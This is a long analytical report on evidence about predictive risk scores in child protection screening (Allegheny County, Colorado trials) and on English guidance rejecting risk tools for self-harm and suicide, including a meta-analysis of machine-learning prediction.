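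The abuse cases are a useful check because the tool played no part in the decision to investigate them. For example, the share of investigated children whose families the county went on to serve fell by 20 per cent, but the tool probably did not cause this, since the same share fell by 18 per cent in abuse cases. But about a year of the 17-month "after" period overlapped with the pandemic, and the county had also changed other policies. Fewer removals could mean that investigations had helped families in time, or that the agency had become slower to remove children. This evaluation is the only main one to cover the wider low-risk rule, because the data in the 2026 study of racial disparities stop just before the rule took effect.

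### Injuries and the default threshold

None of these outcomes is quite the same as harm to a child, so researchers once linked the scores to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. The Auckland University of Technology's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020) reports that children with high scores were nine times as likely as those with low scores to be treated for an injury caused by abuse, and ten times as likely to be treated for self-harm or attempted suicide. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the university's team that built the tool, also co-wrote the study. She thinks the study settles the debate about whether removal is an acceptable proxy for harm.

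This is good evidence that the scores track real danger, but it does not settle the debate. Many scores in the middle of the scale could still be wrong, even with a large difference between the two ends. Doctors' judgement also affects which injuries count as abuse, and several studies cited by Rittenhouse and her co-authors suggest that doctors suspect abuse more readily when a child is Black. That objection applies less to the self-harm result.

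A later study comes closer to showing that acting on a high score helps. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above the threshold for a default investigation with children just below it. Those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the two months after the report, and the effects were similar across races, ages and sexes. VioGén's cut-offs would allow the same kind of test.

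Investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail. The authors think the children's health improved because of the investigation itself, not because a parent was arrested or the child was removed. The result supports investigating more families near that threshold. It does not show that the model chooses those families better than an experienced screener would, and it does not apply to families at the low end, where the default is to do nothing.

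### Black and white families

About 13 per cent of the county's population is Black, but half of the reports involve a Black child. Critics expected a model trained on the agency's past decisions to make this disparity worse at the next stage. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan tested that by comparing 79,725 discretionary reports made before and after August 2016. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose in the article that they helped build the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data consultancy.

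Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, it shrank by 3.1 points, or about half. The gap narrowed most among reports scoring 18 to 20, by 6 points, or 65 per cent. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

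The gap in removals within three months also fell by about half. When the researchers used abuse cases as a comparison group, they estimated a similar fall of 1.7 points, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. The county's research review still gives larger reductions from a 2023 draft of the study, including 83 per cent for investigations of the highest-risk reports.

A smaller gap would be no improvement if screeners had achieved it by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating white families for no reason. The researchers therefore counted two kinds of mistake, as a share of all discretionary reports:

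| | Black children, before → after | White children, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Report closed, then a child removed within 6 months | 3.0% → 2.7% | 1.5% → 1.2% |
| Family investigated, no child removed within 6 months | 42.8% → 41.2% | 37.0% → 35.6% |
| Family investigated, no allegation upheld | 24.8% → 20.2% | 21.7% → 17.8% |

Every rate fell. The most important change is in the first row, where the rate fell by about three reports per thousand for each group. The researchers had no comparison group for this change because the county never closes an abuse report at screening. Among the highest-scoring reports, screeners missed fewer removals but also investigated more families whose children were not later removed. The researchers argue that these investigations may still lead to useful help, and the study of the default threshold supports this.

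The researchers attribute much of the narrower gap to the high-risk default. It appears to have limited screeners' discretion over Black families and also led to investigating white families who would previously have been screened out. If so, the benefit came from the part of the system closest to automation, and an advisory score with no default might have narrowed the gap less.

### Wrong scores on the screen

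The county's supervisors override the tool far more often than Spanish police override VioGén. They rejected about a quarter of high-risk defaults in an early study that the county cites. A software fault later let researchers check whether such overrides were sensible.

During the first year or so, database queries sometimes returned zeros where a family had a history, so some screeners saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some differed enough to change which rule applied.

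Staff had clearly started using the tool. They still investigated about 45 per cent of discretionary reports overall, but the rate for reports that warranted the high-risk flag rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They did not follow the tool blindly, investigating 66 per cent of reports when the screen showed the flag and 57 per cent when it showed the flag by mistake.

Staff were better at spotting danger that the score had missed. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators, who had not seen any score, then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15 per cent of the second.

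Screeners had more trouble correcting false alarms. When the displayed score was too high, they were hardly less likely to investigate, except at the top of the scale. Even there, more than half of the mistaken flags ended in an investigation, although some of those families may have warranted one for other reasons.

This is some of the best field evidence that human review can work, but it concerns errors that screeners could check against the records. The correct history was still in the data warehouse, and the screeners had learned to read it before the tool existed. They could also hear what the caller said. A model can still be wrong about a family when it runs correctly, and the records would then contain no correct answer for the screener to find.

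Staff may also become less skilled at reading the raw records as experienced workers leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of colleagues who had worked without the tool before its introduction. The newer workers may have been using the scores well or lacked the confidence to disagree with them.

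According to the county's review, screeners interviewed in 2022 did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different information to find out. Some felt pressure to follow it, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree. Before 2016, screeners almost never learned what happened to the families they had judged, unless a child died or nearly died. The county now plans to train new staff in how the tool works and to tell screeners when their overrides tend to improve or weaken decisions, feedback of a kind that Manchester's police officers lacked.

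### If the score had decided alone

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had removed the screeners and investigated every child whose report scored 15 or above. They first calculated that, in discretionary reports, the county would have investigated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points when screeners made the decisions using the tool.

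The county then told the researchers that the data contained errors, including duplicate identities for some children, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The gap was now 17.9 points for the score alone and 7.1 for screeners using it, so the main finding held. In the original data, the score alone had been right more often than the screeners, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but in the corrected data it was right less often, by 48.4 to 50.4 per cent. The researchers withdrew any claim about which was more accurate.

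Nobody had proposed such a policy, and Rittenhouse and her co-authors dismiss the exercise as purely theoretical. The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 15, staff would have investigated 58 per cent of children, more than they actually did. With a cut-off of 18, the corrected rates are 32.5 per cent for Black children and 20.8 per cent for white children, a gap of about 12 points. That is still wider than the screeners' gap, even though the county would have investigated far fewer families.

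Interviews suggest how staff narrowed the racial disparity. One worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes the worker as saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A model can also learn to discount old convictions, but only by as much as the past data support.

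One research team found that racial disparities were smaller when staff used the score than they would have been under the score alone. Another found that disparities were smaller when staff used the score than when they had no score. These findings can both be true, but the size of the second effect is uncertain. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the racial gap in staff decisions fell only from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after. Those figures count children instead of reports, end in 2018 and are not adjusted for other changes, which may explain some of the difference from the second team's result.

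### Poverty, disability and the right to object

Many objections to the tool concern which families' lives appear in its data. WITF (2021) quotes the writer Virginia Eubanks, who points out that the county has no records of parents who pay for private counselling or drug treatment. The model may therefore have different data on two mothers with the same addiction if only one uses a public clinic. An older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists a 2018 reply accusing Eubanks of "numerous inaccuracies".

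The county's better answer is that it stopped using public assistance data that same year, though the remaining records can still reflect poverty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes the reply from the tool's creators that such information may be justified if it makes predictions more accurate. That defence is reasonable if poverty puts children in more danger, and there is evidence that it does, but weak if poverty mainly makes families more visible to officials. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners did not override high-risk scores more often in richer neighbourhoods, but this tests whether the overrides were fair, not whether the scores were.

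Disability raises a similar problem. The ACLU's audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the tool marked parents with disabilities as "risky", partly through behavioural health records, according to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups. By January 2023, the US Justice Department was examining possible discrimination against disabled families, the Associated Press reported in WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023).

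The county's general defence of its data is that screeners could already see all of it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) uses this argument to dismiss concerns about consent and privacy. The argument is stronger for privacy than for disability. A screener who reads that a mother once had treatment for depression can decide that it is irrelevant to the report, but the model weights it according to past data and shows the screener only the total score.

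Families cannot easily challenge that total. HRDAG (2023), the second audit group, objects that some of the tool's predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and leave them no recourse. According to the MacArthur Foundation's summary, the tool also has no way to amend past data. Burke's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* describes a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents in family court and fears she is now fighting something she cannot see.

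The county replies that it has published its methods and evaluations, invited in outside researchers, and kept the score away from investigators. It has been unusually open, and De-Arteaga and colleagues praise it for disclosing the software fault. But a mother cannot learn from a published method that the county linked her to another woman's jail record. By the time she goes to court, the judge will be considering the investigator's findings, and it will be too late to prevent the investigation by correcting the score. If the county wrongly closes a report about a child, he has even less recourse, because he may never learn that anyone called.

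The review also covers a 2022 study in which parents, lawyers, social workers and charity staff discussed such models. They were mostly hostile. They feared more surveillance, wanted affected families to have a say and thought the money would do more good if given to families. The county says many of their concerns "did not appear justified" and notes that nobody had shown them the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence might have changed some minds about bias, but it has no bearing on whether the county should spend the money on prediction.

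### Oregon's withdrawal

Rittenhouse and her co-authors cite two other agencies where the same concerns held back predictive tools. Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using a similar screening tool in 2022, after critics warned that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California's Department of Social Services abandoned plans for a predictive tool, partly because of worries about racial equity.

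The Allegheny results suggest that the fear was reasonable but not always right. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann examined more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. He found that predictive tools reduced the number of Black and Hispanic children whom agencies confirmed as maltreated, while increasing confirmations among high-risk children.

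Neither study shows that Oregon made a mistake. Rittenhouse and her co-authors warn other agencies not to assume they will get the same results, since much of the effect seems to depend on Allegheny's high-risk default. But withdrawing a tool does not guarantee fairer decisions, because Allegheny's screeners had a gap of almost 11 points without one. To judge Oregon's decision, researchers would need the state's investigation rates for Black and white families before, during and after its use of the tool.

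## Field trials of risk scores in child protection teams

The before-and-after comparisons in Allegheny cannot fully separate the tool's effect from other changes in those years. Randomly choosing which families' scores staff may see avoids most of this problem. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports such a trial in a large Colorado county. The trial provides the most direct evidence so far on whether a risk score makes children safer.

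### Teams with a score and teams without

Three or four teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports from the hotline. One member looked up the family's records while another typed notes, and the team discussed the case until everyone agreed whether to send an investigator. The teams sent one for about 30 per cent of the children.

Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre in Auckland, which led the work on the Allegheny tool, also built this one. It uses past child welfare records to estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, and shows the result as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5 per cent, 15 means 14 per cent and 20 means 48 per cent. The score does not use the current report. Workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, and they were free to ignore the score.

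Between November 2020 and March 2022, the software showed the scores for some households, chosen at random, and hid them for others. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Grimon and Mills analysed 4,681 children. They excluded about a third of the children randomised, mostly because a normal team never discussed the report or a relative was already in the trial. Teams wrote down the score for at least 73 per cent of the children whose scores they could see.

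The outcomes came from hospital records across the state, so unlike removals, they did not depend on the agency's decisions. Grimon and Mills counted visits starting 30 days after the report, to exclude care that an investigator might have arranged. They also built one index of harm from six kinds of visit linked to abuse or neglect, including injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergency visits. The last interval in the table was calculated from the published standard error.

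| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% fewer) | −0.065 to −0.003 |
| Index of harm, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.091 to −0.009 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (about 60% fewer) | −1.4 to −0.4 points |

The teams achieved this without investigating more families. Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not, and the overall improvement was about a ninth of that gap.

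The 21 per cent figure is uncertain. Its interval runs from a fall of 2 per cent to one of 39 per cent, and the more usual 95 per cent interval would include no effect. The evidence for the index is a little stronger, but Grimon and Mills had not specified in advance how they would combine the six measures. They had not planned the test of the worst 1 per cent either.

The injury effect is also surprisingly large. A fall of 0.034 admissions per child means 3.4 fewer for every 100 children, of whom the teams investigated about 30. If the score led them to redirect 10 of those investigations, each of the 10 would have had to prevent a third of an admission, about twice the average per child. This is possible because a few children suffer much of the harm, but the true effect may well be smaller.

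For 11 per cent of the children assigned to have their score shown, the team tried to view it but the system could not display it. These children fared no better than those whose scores were hidden, which supports the main result.

### Better choices with the same number of visits

The chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it. This suggests the teams did not simply obey the score, since doing so would have led them to investigate more high-scoring children.

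When teams had a risk score, they chose different children to investigate from among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries in 6 per cent of the children they visited when the team had no score and in about 11 per cent when it had one, although the investigators did not normally see the scores. There is weaker evidence that children whose reports the teams closed also came to somewhat less harm when the team had seen a score. The agency did not investigate those children, so the difference suggests that teams had become better at deciding which reports to close.

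When teams had a score available, their notes were about 7 per cent more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 6.5 per cent more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's past, so they could give more attention to the current report. In the nurse's case, a team might have spent less time counting old reports and more time considering that the father had moved out and then come back.

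Nearly all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This pattern fits the explanation, but word counts are indirect evidence. The researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's history. A trial could test this by giving some teams a plain summary of the records instead of a score.

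### Estimating what the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and therefore a low score. It also prohibits investigating a family with a long history if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills had to estimate what a score-only rule would have done, using data on the children whose scores the teams could not see.

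In an invented example, the teams without scores review 100 children and investigate 30. The estimate then works as follows:

1. Rank the children by score and assume that the rule investigates the top 30, so that it makes as many visits as the teams did.
2. Sort the children into four groups, according to what the team did and what the rule would have done.
3. Where the team and the rule agree, use the harm that the hospital records show.
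4. Where the team investigated but the rule would not have, assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
5. Where the team closed the report but the rule would have investigated, subtract an assumed benefit from the harm the child suffered. The result cannot fall below the level for a child with no hospital visits.
6. Average the harm over all 100 children, repeat the calculation for a range of assumed benefits, and compare the results with those of the teams that had the score.

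| | Rule would investigate | Rule would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 10 children: recorded harm | 20 children: recorded harm, assumed to be no worse without a visit |
| Team closed the report | 20 children: recorded harm minus an assumed benefit | 50 children: recorded harm |

The fourth step favors the rule because it counts the benefits of the investigations the rule adds but counts no harm from the ones it drops. Under these assumptions, the rule could not do worse than the teams without scores. Even so, the teams with the score did better than the rule unless an investigation reduced harm by at least one standard deviation, which is about twice the foster care gap. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Grimon and Mills acknowledge this, though they state more confidently in their abstract that people with the score would outperform automation.

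The estimate also assumes that investigations never make a child worse off. If some do, a rule that did not investigate those families could do better than the supposed best case. The method assumes the same benefit for every child, apart from the lower limit, so it does not allow for some families gaining much more from a visit than others with the same recorded harm.

A more important limit is that the trial tested a weak rule, which ranked children by their history and could not use what the caller had reported. Current AI systems can read the caller's account, and a rule based on both the history and the account might do much better. To test what better predictions could achieve, Grimon and Mills ranked the children by the harm they later suffered, which no real system could know. That perfect ranking beat the teams that had the score only if an investigation reduced harm by more than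 half a standard deviation. The trial therefore gives little reason to replace a team with this score, but it cannot show that people would outperform every future system.

Grimon and Mills also considered partial automation, in which teams would have to investigate the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports were closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Compulsory investigation might have helped considerably where teams lacked the tool, but teams that could see the score had already found many of the children it would have caught. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the high-risk default seems to have produced much of the change.

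### Risk and the benefit of an investigation

A child's risk is the chance of harm if the agency does nothing. The benefit of an investigation is how much it would reduce that chance:

benefit = risk without an investigation − risk with one

Suppose one child has a 40 per cent chance of serious harm, which an investigation would reduce to 38 per cent. Another has a 15 per cent chance, which an investigation would reduce to 5 per cent. A risk score ranks the first child higher, but investigating the second would reduce the chance of serious harm by five times as much.

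High-scoring children may often be, like the first child, already known to the agency. In the Colorado county, the agency had within the previous year investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score, and many already had an open case. Another visit to these families might tell the agency little. The boy in the nurse's report may have a low score because the agency barely knows his family, and a first visit might do more for him.

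Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams were partly judging who would benefit, which would explain how outcomes improved without more visits to high-scoring children. This is reasonable, but nobody measured the benefit for each child. The direct evidence concerns risk. With the score available, the teams investigated more children who already had injuries and closed the reports of children who later came to less harm. They may simply have become better at spotting dangers the score missed.

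An agency could try to build a model that predicts benefit instead of risk. Ordinary records are a poor basis for one because workers investigate the families they are most worried about. Threshold comparisons like the one in Allegheny are also limited, because they cover only families near the threshold.

### A score that only morning teams could see

The trial's results look less secure when compared with those from the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied. That county introduced a very similar model in December 2021, but only morning teams could see the score because of a technical fault in the case management system. This allowed Haim and Vaithianathan to compare morning and afternoon decisions. They used about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child on one report.

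Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score led to slightly fewer investigations of low-risk families. When teams did act on low-risk reports, they more often chose the less formal assessment. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects faded over time, even though teams looked at the score more often. The researchers suggest that workers had either learned what they could from the score or stopped paying attention to it.

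This evidence is much weaker than it looks from the number of records, which is 6,845 in some of the main analyses and about 22,800 in others. The researchers describe a method that compares how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, but they concede that unreliable time records made this comparison impossible. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, the opposite of what a tool that reduces investigations would produce by itself. The morning and afternoon teams also received somewhat different reports.

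The estimates depend on whether the researchers compare reports by use of the score or by its availability. Low-risk families were about 9 percentage points less likely to face an investigation when teams used the score, and about 4 points less likely when it was available. In the comparison by availability, investigations of high-risk families also appear to rise by about 5 points. One analysis links use of the tool to fewer new reports about the same children within two years, but another links it to more.

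Haim and Vaithianathan propose giving the score a stronger role. An agency could presume that reports with high risk scores need investigating, and require teams to give reasons when they disagree. This might stop the effect from fading, but the study does not show that the added investigations would help children. It found only that the score predicts removal better than the teams' decisions do, and the teams were not trying to predict removal.

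### Disagreement in Douglas County

Recordings of meetings show more directly how workers use a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which was testing a similar tool. Teams discussed 207 reports, averaging about 12 minutes each, and could see a score for some of them. Their instructions were to look at the score only after discussing the case and reaching an initial view.

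When the score matched the workers' existing view, they took it as confirmation and moved on. They found mid-range scores useless because they had to either investigate the report or close it. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage chance of removal for each score, but the workers discussed only the score.

When the score contradicted workers' judgment, they usually explained why it was wrong. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the old concerns behind the score. Another team thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. Workers also expected the tool to miss recent events, such as a divorce that had led a parent to drink.

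Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool could not take account of the new report. Others rested on mistakes, such as assuming that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, when this tool did not use criminal records. Some workers admitted that they had not read the training material, and without knowing what the score included, they could hardly judge what it had missed.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse because important details were missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uneasy, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

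A statistical test found no significant link between scores and decisions, but with so few reports it would have missed a modest one. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them. The tool was new, but they showed no general hostility to it. Spanish police keep VioGén's risk level in about 95 per cent of cases, but that level is an official classification with protective measures attached, whereas the Douglas County score required no action.

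### How a score can help without changing a verdict

In the Colorado trial, a worker read out the caller's account, someone opened the score, and then the team deliberated. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after it had decided. A score shown before the discussion can influence which questions people ask, while one shown afterwards mainly gives them something to agree with or dismiss. The transcripts show when a team reversed a decision after seeing a score, but not what it would have discussed if it had seen the score earlier.

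Investigation rates can also stay the same when teams choose different children to investigate. Suppose ten children each have a score of 18, and a team that sees the score and a team that doesn't each investigate three of them. The team that sees the score may have chosen the three who most needed a visit. The Colorado results fit this pattern, and they could have occurred even if workers did not follow the score or agree with it.

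The difference in timing is a plausible explanation, but no trial has tested it by randomly varying when workers see the score. Having people decide first, as Ujué Agudo suggested for VioGén, guards against deference to the machine. But if the timing explanation is right, this may also lose the score's main benefit, which is to direct the discussion. As a compromise, each worker could write down a private view before seeing the score, and the group could discuss the case afterwards.

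Fading attention could explain the western county's results. If workers learn to guess the score from a family's history, as the Douglas County teams did for fun, they learn less from seeing it each time. In the Colorado trial, the benefits were similar for children who entered during the first three quarters of enrolment but disappeared for those who entered in the last quarter. Grimon and Mills suspect this was because those children had the shortest follow-up, but the trial was too small to rule out real fading.

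Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. Only the Colorado trial combined randomisation with hospital outcomes, and its effects were modest. Eiermann and colleagues mention a larger randomised trial in Douglas County, in which teams with the score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. Grimon and Mills say that the pandemic disrupted that trial and that it was too small to detect effects on children.

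In other settings, workers do act in line with the score. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo describe their randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, but some of the fall may result directly from the placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the reports.

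### Small groups and the developers' part

Critics of these tools worry most about the families on whom the trials have the least data. Only 170 of the 4,681 children in the Colorado trial were recorded as Black. When teams could not see the score, they were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. The gap largely disappeared when they could see it, but some of the groups compared had only about 23 children. Across all scores, the racial gap fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

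The same caution applies to the finding that the score halved differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, because none of those reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four combined, but Grimon and Mills have since traced it to an error in how they used their statistical software.

They also estimated that following the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams without scores did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children. The estimate of who would be investigated is more reliable than the estimate of harm, because it requires only the scores and not a guess about what each investigation would achieve. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton County.

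The tool's developers took part in much of this research. Vaithianathan co-wrote the study of the western county. In the Colorado trial, her centre supplied the scores and ran the randomisation, while Grimon and Mills, who work at other universities, did the analysis. They registered the trial in advance and used hospital data that the developers had not had. Eiermann and colleagues had no part in building the Douglas County tool. Their account is the least favourable of the three, although they also asked a different question.

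The centre's role in the randomisation mattered because the centre made mistakes. For several months its system overwrote some families' assignments, and Grimon and Mills excluded the 238 children affected. An attempted repair then moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with scores. Assuming that none of the 80 had a harmful hospital visit, the fall in injuries shrinks from 0.034 to 0.029 per child and the evidence for it weakens further. The mistakes do not overturn the result, but a new trial by a team independent of the developers would be more useful than another analysis of the same data.

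### Other counties and the English test

The Colorado county is richer than the United States as a whole, and 92 per cent of its population is white. State law requires its workers to decide in groups, so they can question a colleague who misreads a score. A screener working alone on a night shift has no colleague to catch the mistake. Grimon and Mills found no clear difference in harm reduction between larger and smaller teams, but they could not compare teams with people working alone.

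Eiermann (2024) found that adopting predictive tools had different effects across 121 US counties, with no overall fall in later confirmed maltreatment. Confirmations rose among poorer children. The tools differed in design and in the decisions they supported, so the average does not reliably predict the effect of any one tool. The study does show that an agency cannot buy a model and assume it will get the Colorado results.

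Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over its first two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills calculate that preventing the maltreatment of 20 children would save public services at least $1.25 million. That number of children comes from the unplanned test of the worst 1 per cent, but the tool would pay for itself even if the saving were a quarter as large.

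In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, published results from machine-learning models it had built with four English local authorities to predict events such as a child's case becoming more serious. None of the models met the accuracy standard that the researchers had set beforehand. On average, the models missed about four in five of the children at risk, and about six in ten of their flags were wrong.

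No working team used those models, so the test measured only how well they predicted. It could not show whether social workers would have corrected the errors or made better decisions with the scores. The Colorado model drew on about 500,000 past records from across the state, far more than a single English authority could supply. The English result is also six years old, so it is a poor guide to how well current models could do with the same files. A local authority considering a model today would need to check its accuracy on local records first, then run a trial to see whether children come to less harm when their workers have the score.

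## Predicting suicide and self-harm in mental health services

The child protection agencies in Allegheny and Colorado give their risk scores different weight, but all of them let staff use one. English guidance on self-harm and suicide tells mental health services not to base care on a risk score, whether a nurse or a computer calculates it.

### The English rules

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. Its *Self-harm* (2022) covers anyone who has intentionally injured or poisoned themselves, whatever the purpose. It tells staff not to use "risk assessment tools and scales" or "global risk stratification into low, medium or high risk" to predict whether someone will self-harm again or die by suicide, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. A service should therefore not turn someone away because they scored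 four out of ten, or because a psychiatrist wrote "low risk" in the notes.

NICE last reviewed the guideline in August 2024 and changed only its presentation. The recommendations are not binding, but NICE expects professionals to take them fully into account. In 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service, published *Staying safe from suicide*, which applies the same rules to every mental health practitioner in England, including those whose patients have never harmed themselves. NHS England also asks services to remove risk categories from their record systems.

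The NICE committee concluded that the tools cannot predict suicide or self-harm accurately. It feared that services could cause more self-harm and distress by using an inaccurate tool to ration treatment. It also thought that categorising people makes their risk look fixed when it is not.

NHS England argues that prediction does not work, and its main evidence is one statistic. Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had assessed four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England calls this the "low-risk paradox".

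The statistic does not show that. As with VioGén, most deaths can occur among people rated low risk simply because most people are rated low risk. Suppose a service rates 950 of its 1,000 patients as low risk, and four of them die by suicide, along with one of the other 50. Four of the five deaths were in the low-risk group, but the other 50 patients were nearly five times as likely to die. The statistic does show that a low rating is a poor reason to stop seeing someone.

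NHS England also argues that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that many people who act on them had no plan to do so shortly before. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast for the coming night, but a weaker reason to distrust one for the next year, because one group of patients can be at much higher risk than another even if nobody can tell when any of them will be in danger.

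### An assessment without a risk level

NICE recommends a psychosocial assessment instead of a score. In this assessment, a mental health professional and the patient try to understand why the patient self-harmed and what would help. The assessment should take place in private and as early as possible, without waiting for medical treatment to finish. Staff should not delay it because of a breath or blood alcohol reading.

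The professional asks what purpose the self-harm serves, since a patient's reasons can vary from one episode to the next. The professional and the patient also discuss past experiences, current problems that could change, upcoming events and anything that protects the patient. Together they then produce a "risk formulation", which summarises the patient's difficulties and why they are happening, as a basis for treatment. Children, older people and people with learning disabilities should see someone experienced in assessing their group.

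NHS England gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed and has not ruled out trying again. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business help to keep him safe. The next worker can do more with these details than with a rating of "medium risk". A doctor could treat the migraines, for instance, and the team could ask Jamil whether his brother might help on bad days.

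The patient may also write a safety plan with the professional. NHS England describes a common version with six steps:

1. Recognise the thoughts, feelings or situations that tend to come before a crisis.
2. Use coping methods that have worked before.
3. Find company or an activity as a distraction.
4. Contact friends or relatives who have agreed to help.
5. Contact a crisis line or mental health professional.
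6. Make the surroundings safer, including by limiting access to anything the person might use to harm themselves.

The patient keeps the plan and decides who else sees it. If concerns about the patient's safety remain, NICE says a professional should provide aftercare within 48 hours of the assessment. It also recommends offering adults a talking treatment based on cognitive behavioural therapy, usually for four to ten sessions.

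The evidence for this kind of assessment is also limited. NICE acknowledges that it relied on the committee's knowledge and experience for most of its recommendations about the assessment, because there were few studies and their quality was a concern.

Under the guidance, staff still have to judge who is in more danger. NICE tells GPs to prioritise a referral if the patient's distress is rising or the self-harm is becoming more frequent. NHS England suggests that a worker tell colleagues, "I'm very concerned about their safety today". A team with ten referrals and three appointments must decide whom to see first without using a risk score or category.

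Clinicians may not be good at predicting self-harm either. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict* summarises a study in which most hand-scored scales predicted repeat self-harm no better than clinicians or the patients themselves, and some did considerably worse. This is a good reason to drop those scales, but it also means clinicians' ratings were often no more accurate than scales NICE considers too inaccurate to use.

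### What machine learning added

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the algorithms were no better than the old scales, although researchers had hoped they would be. It pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

The table gives their pooled results for cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients. The base rates are for one year. The positive likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should raise the estimate of someone's risk.

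| Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 0.7% | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 2.1% | 17% |
| Either | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 1.6% | 9% |

The models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die, and most of their flags were false alarms. Many individual studies reported much better results, often because of their design. In a case-control study, researchers choose a set of people who self-harmed and a set who did not, often in equal numbers. When half the sample has self-harmed, the positive predictive value looks far higher than it would be in a clinic. The pooled AUC for self-harm was 0.93 in case-control studies and 0.80 in cohort studies. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of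 bias.

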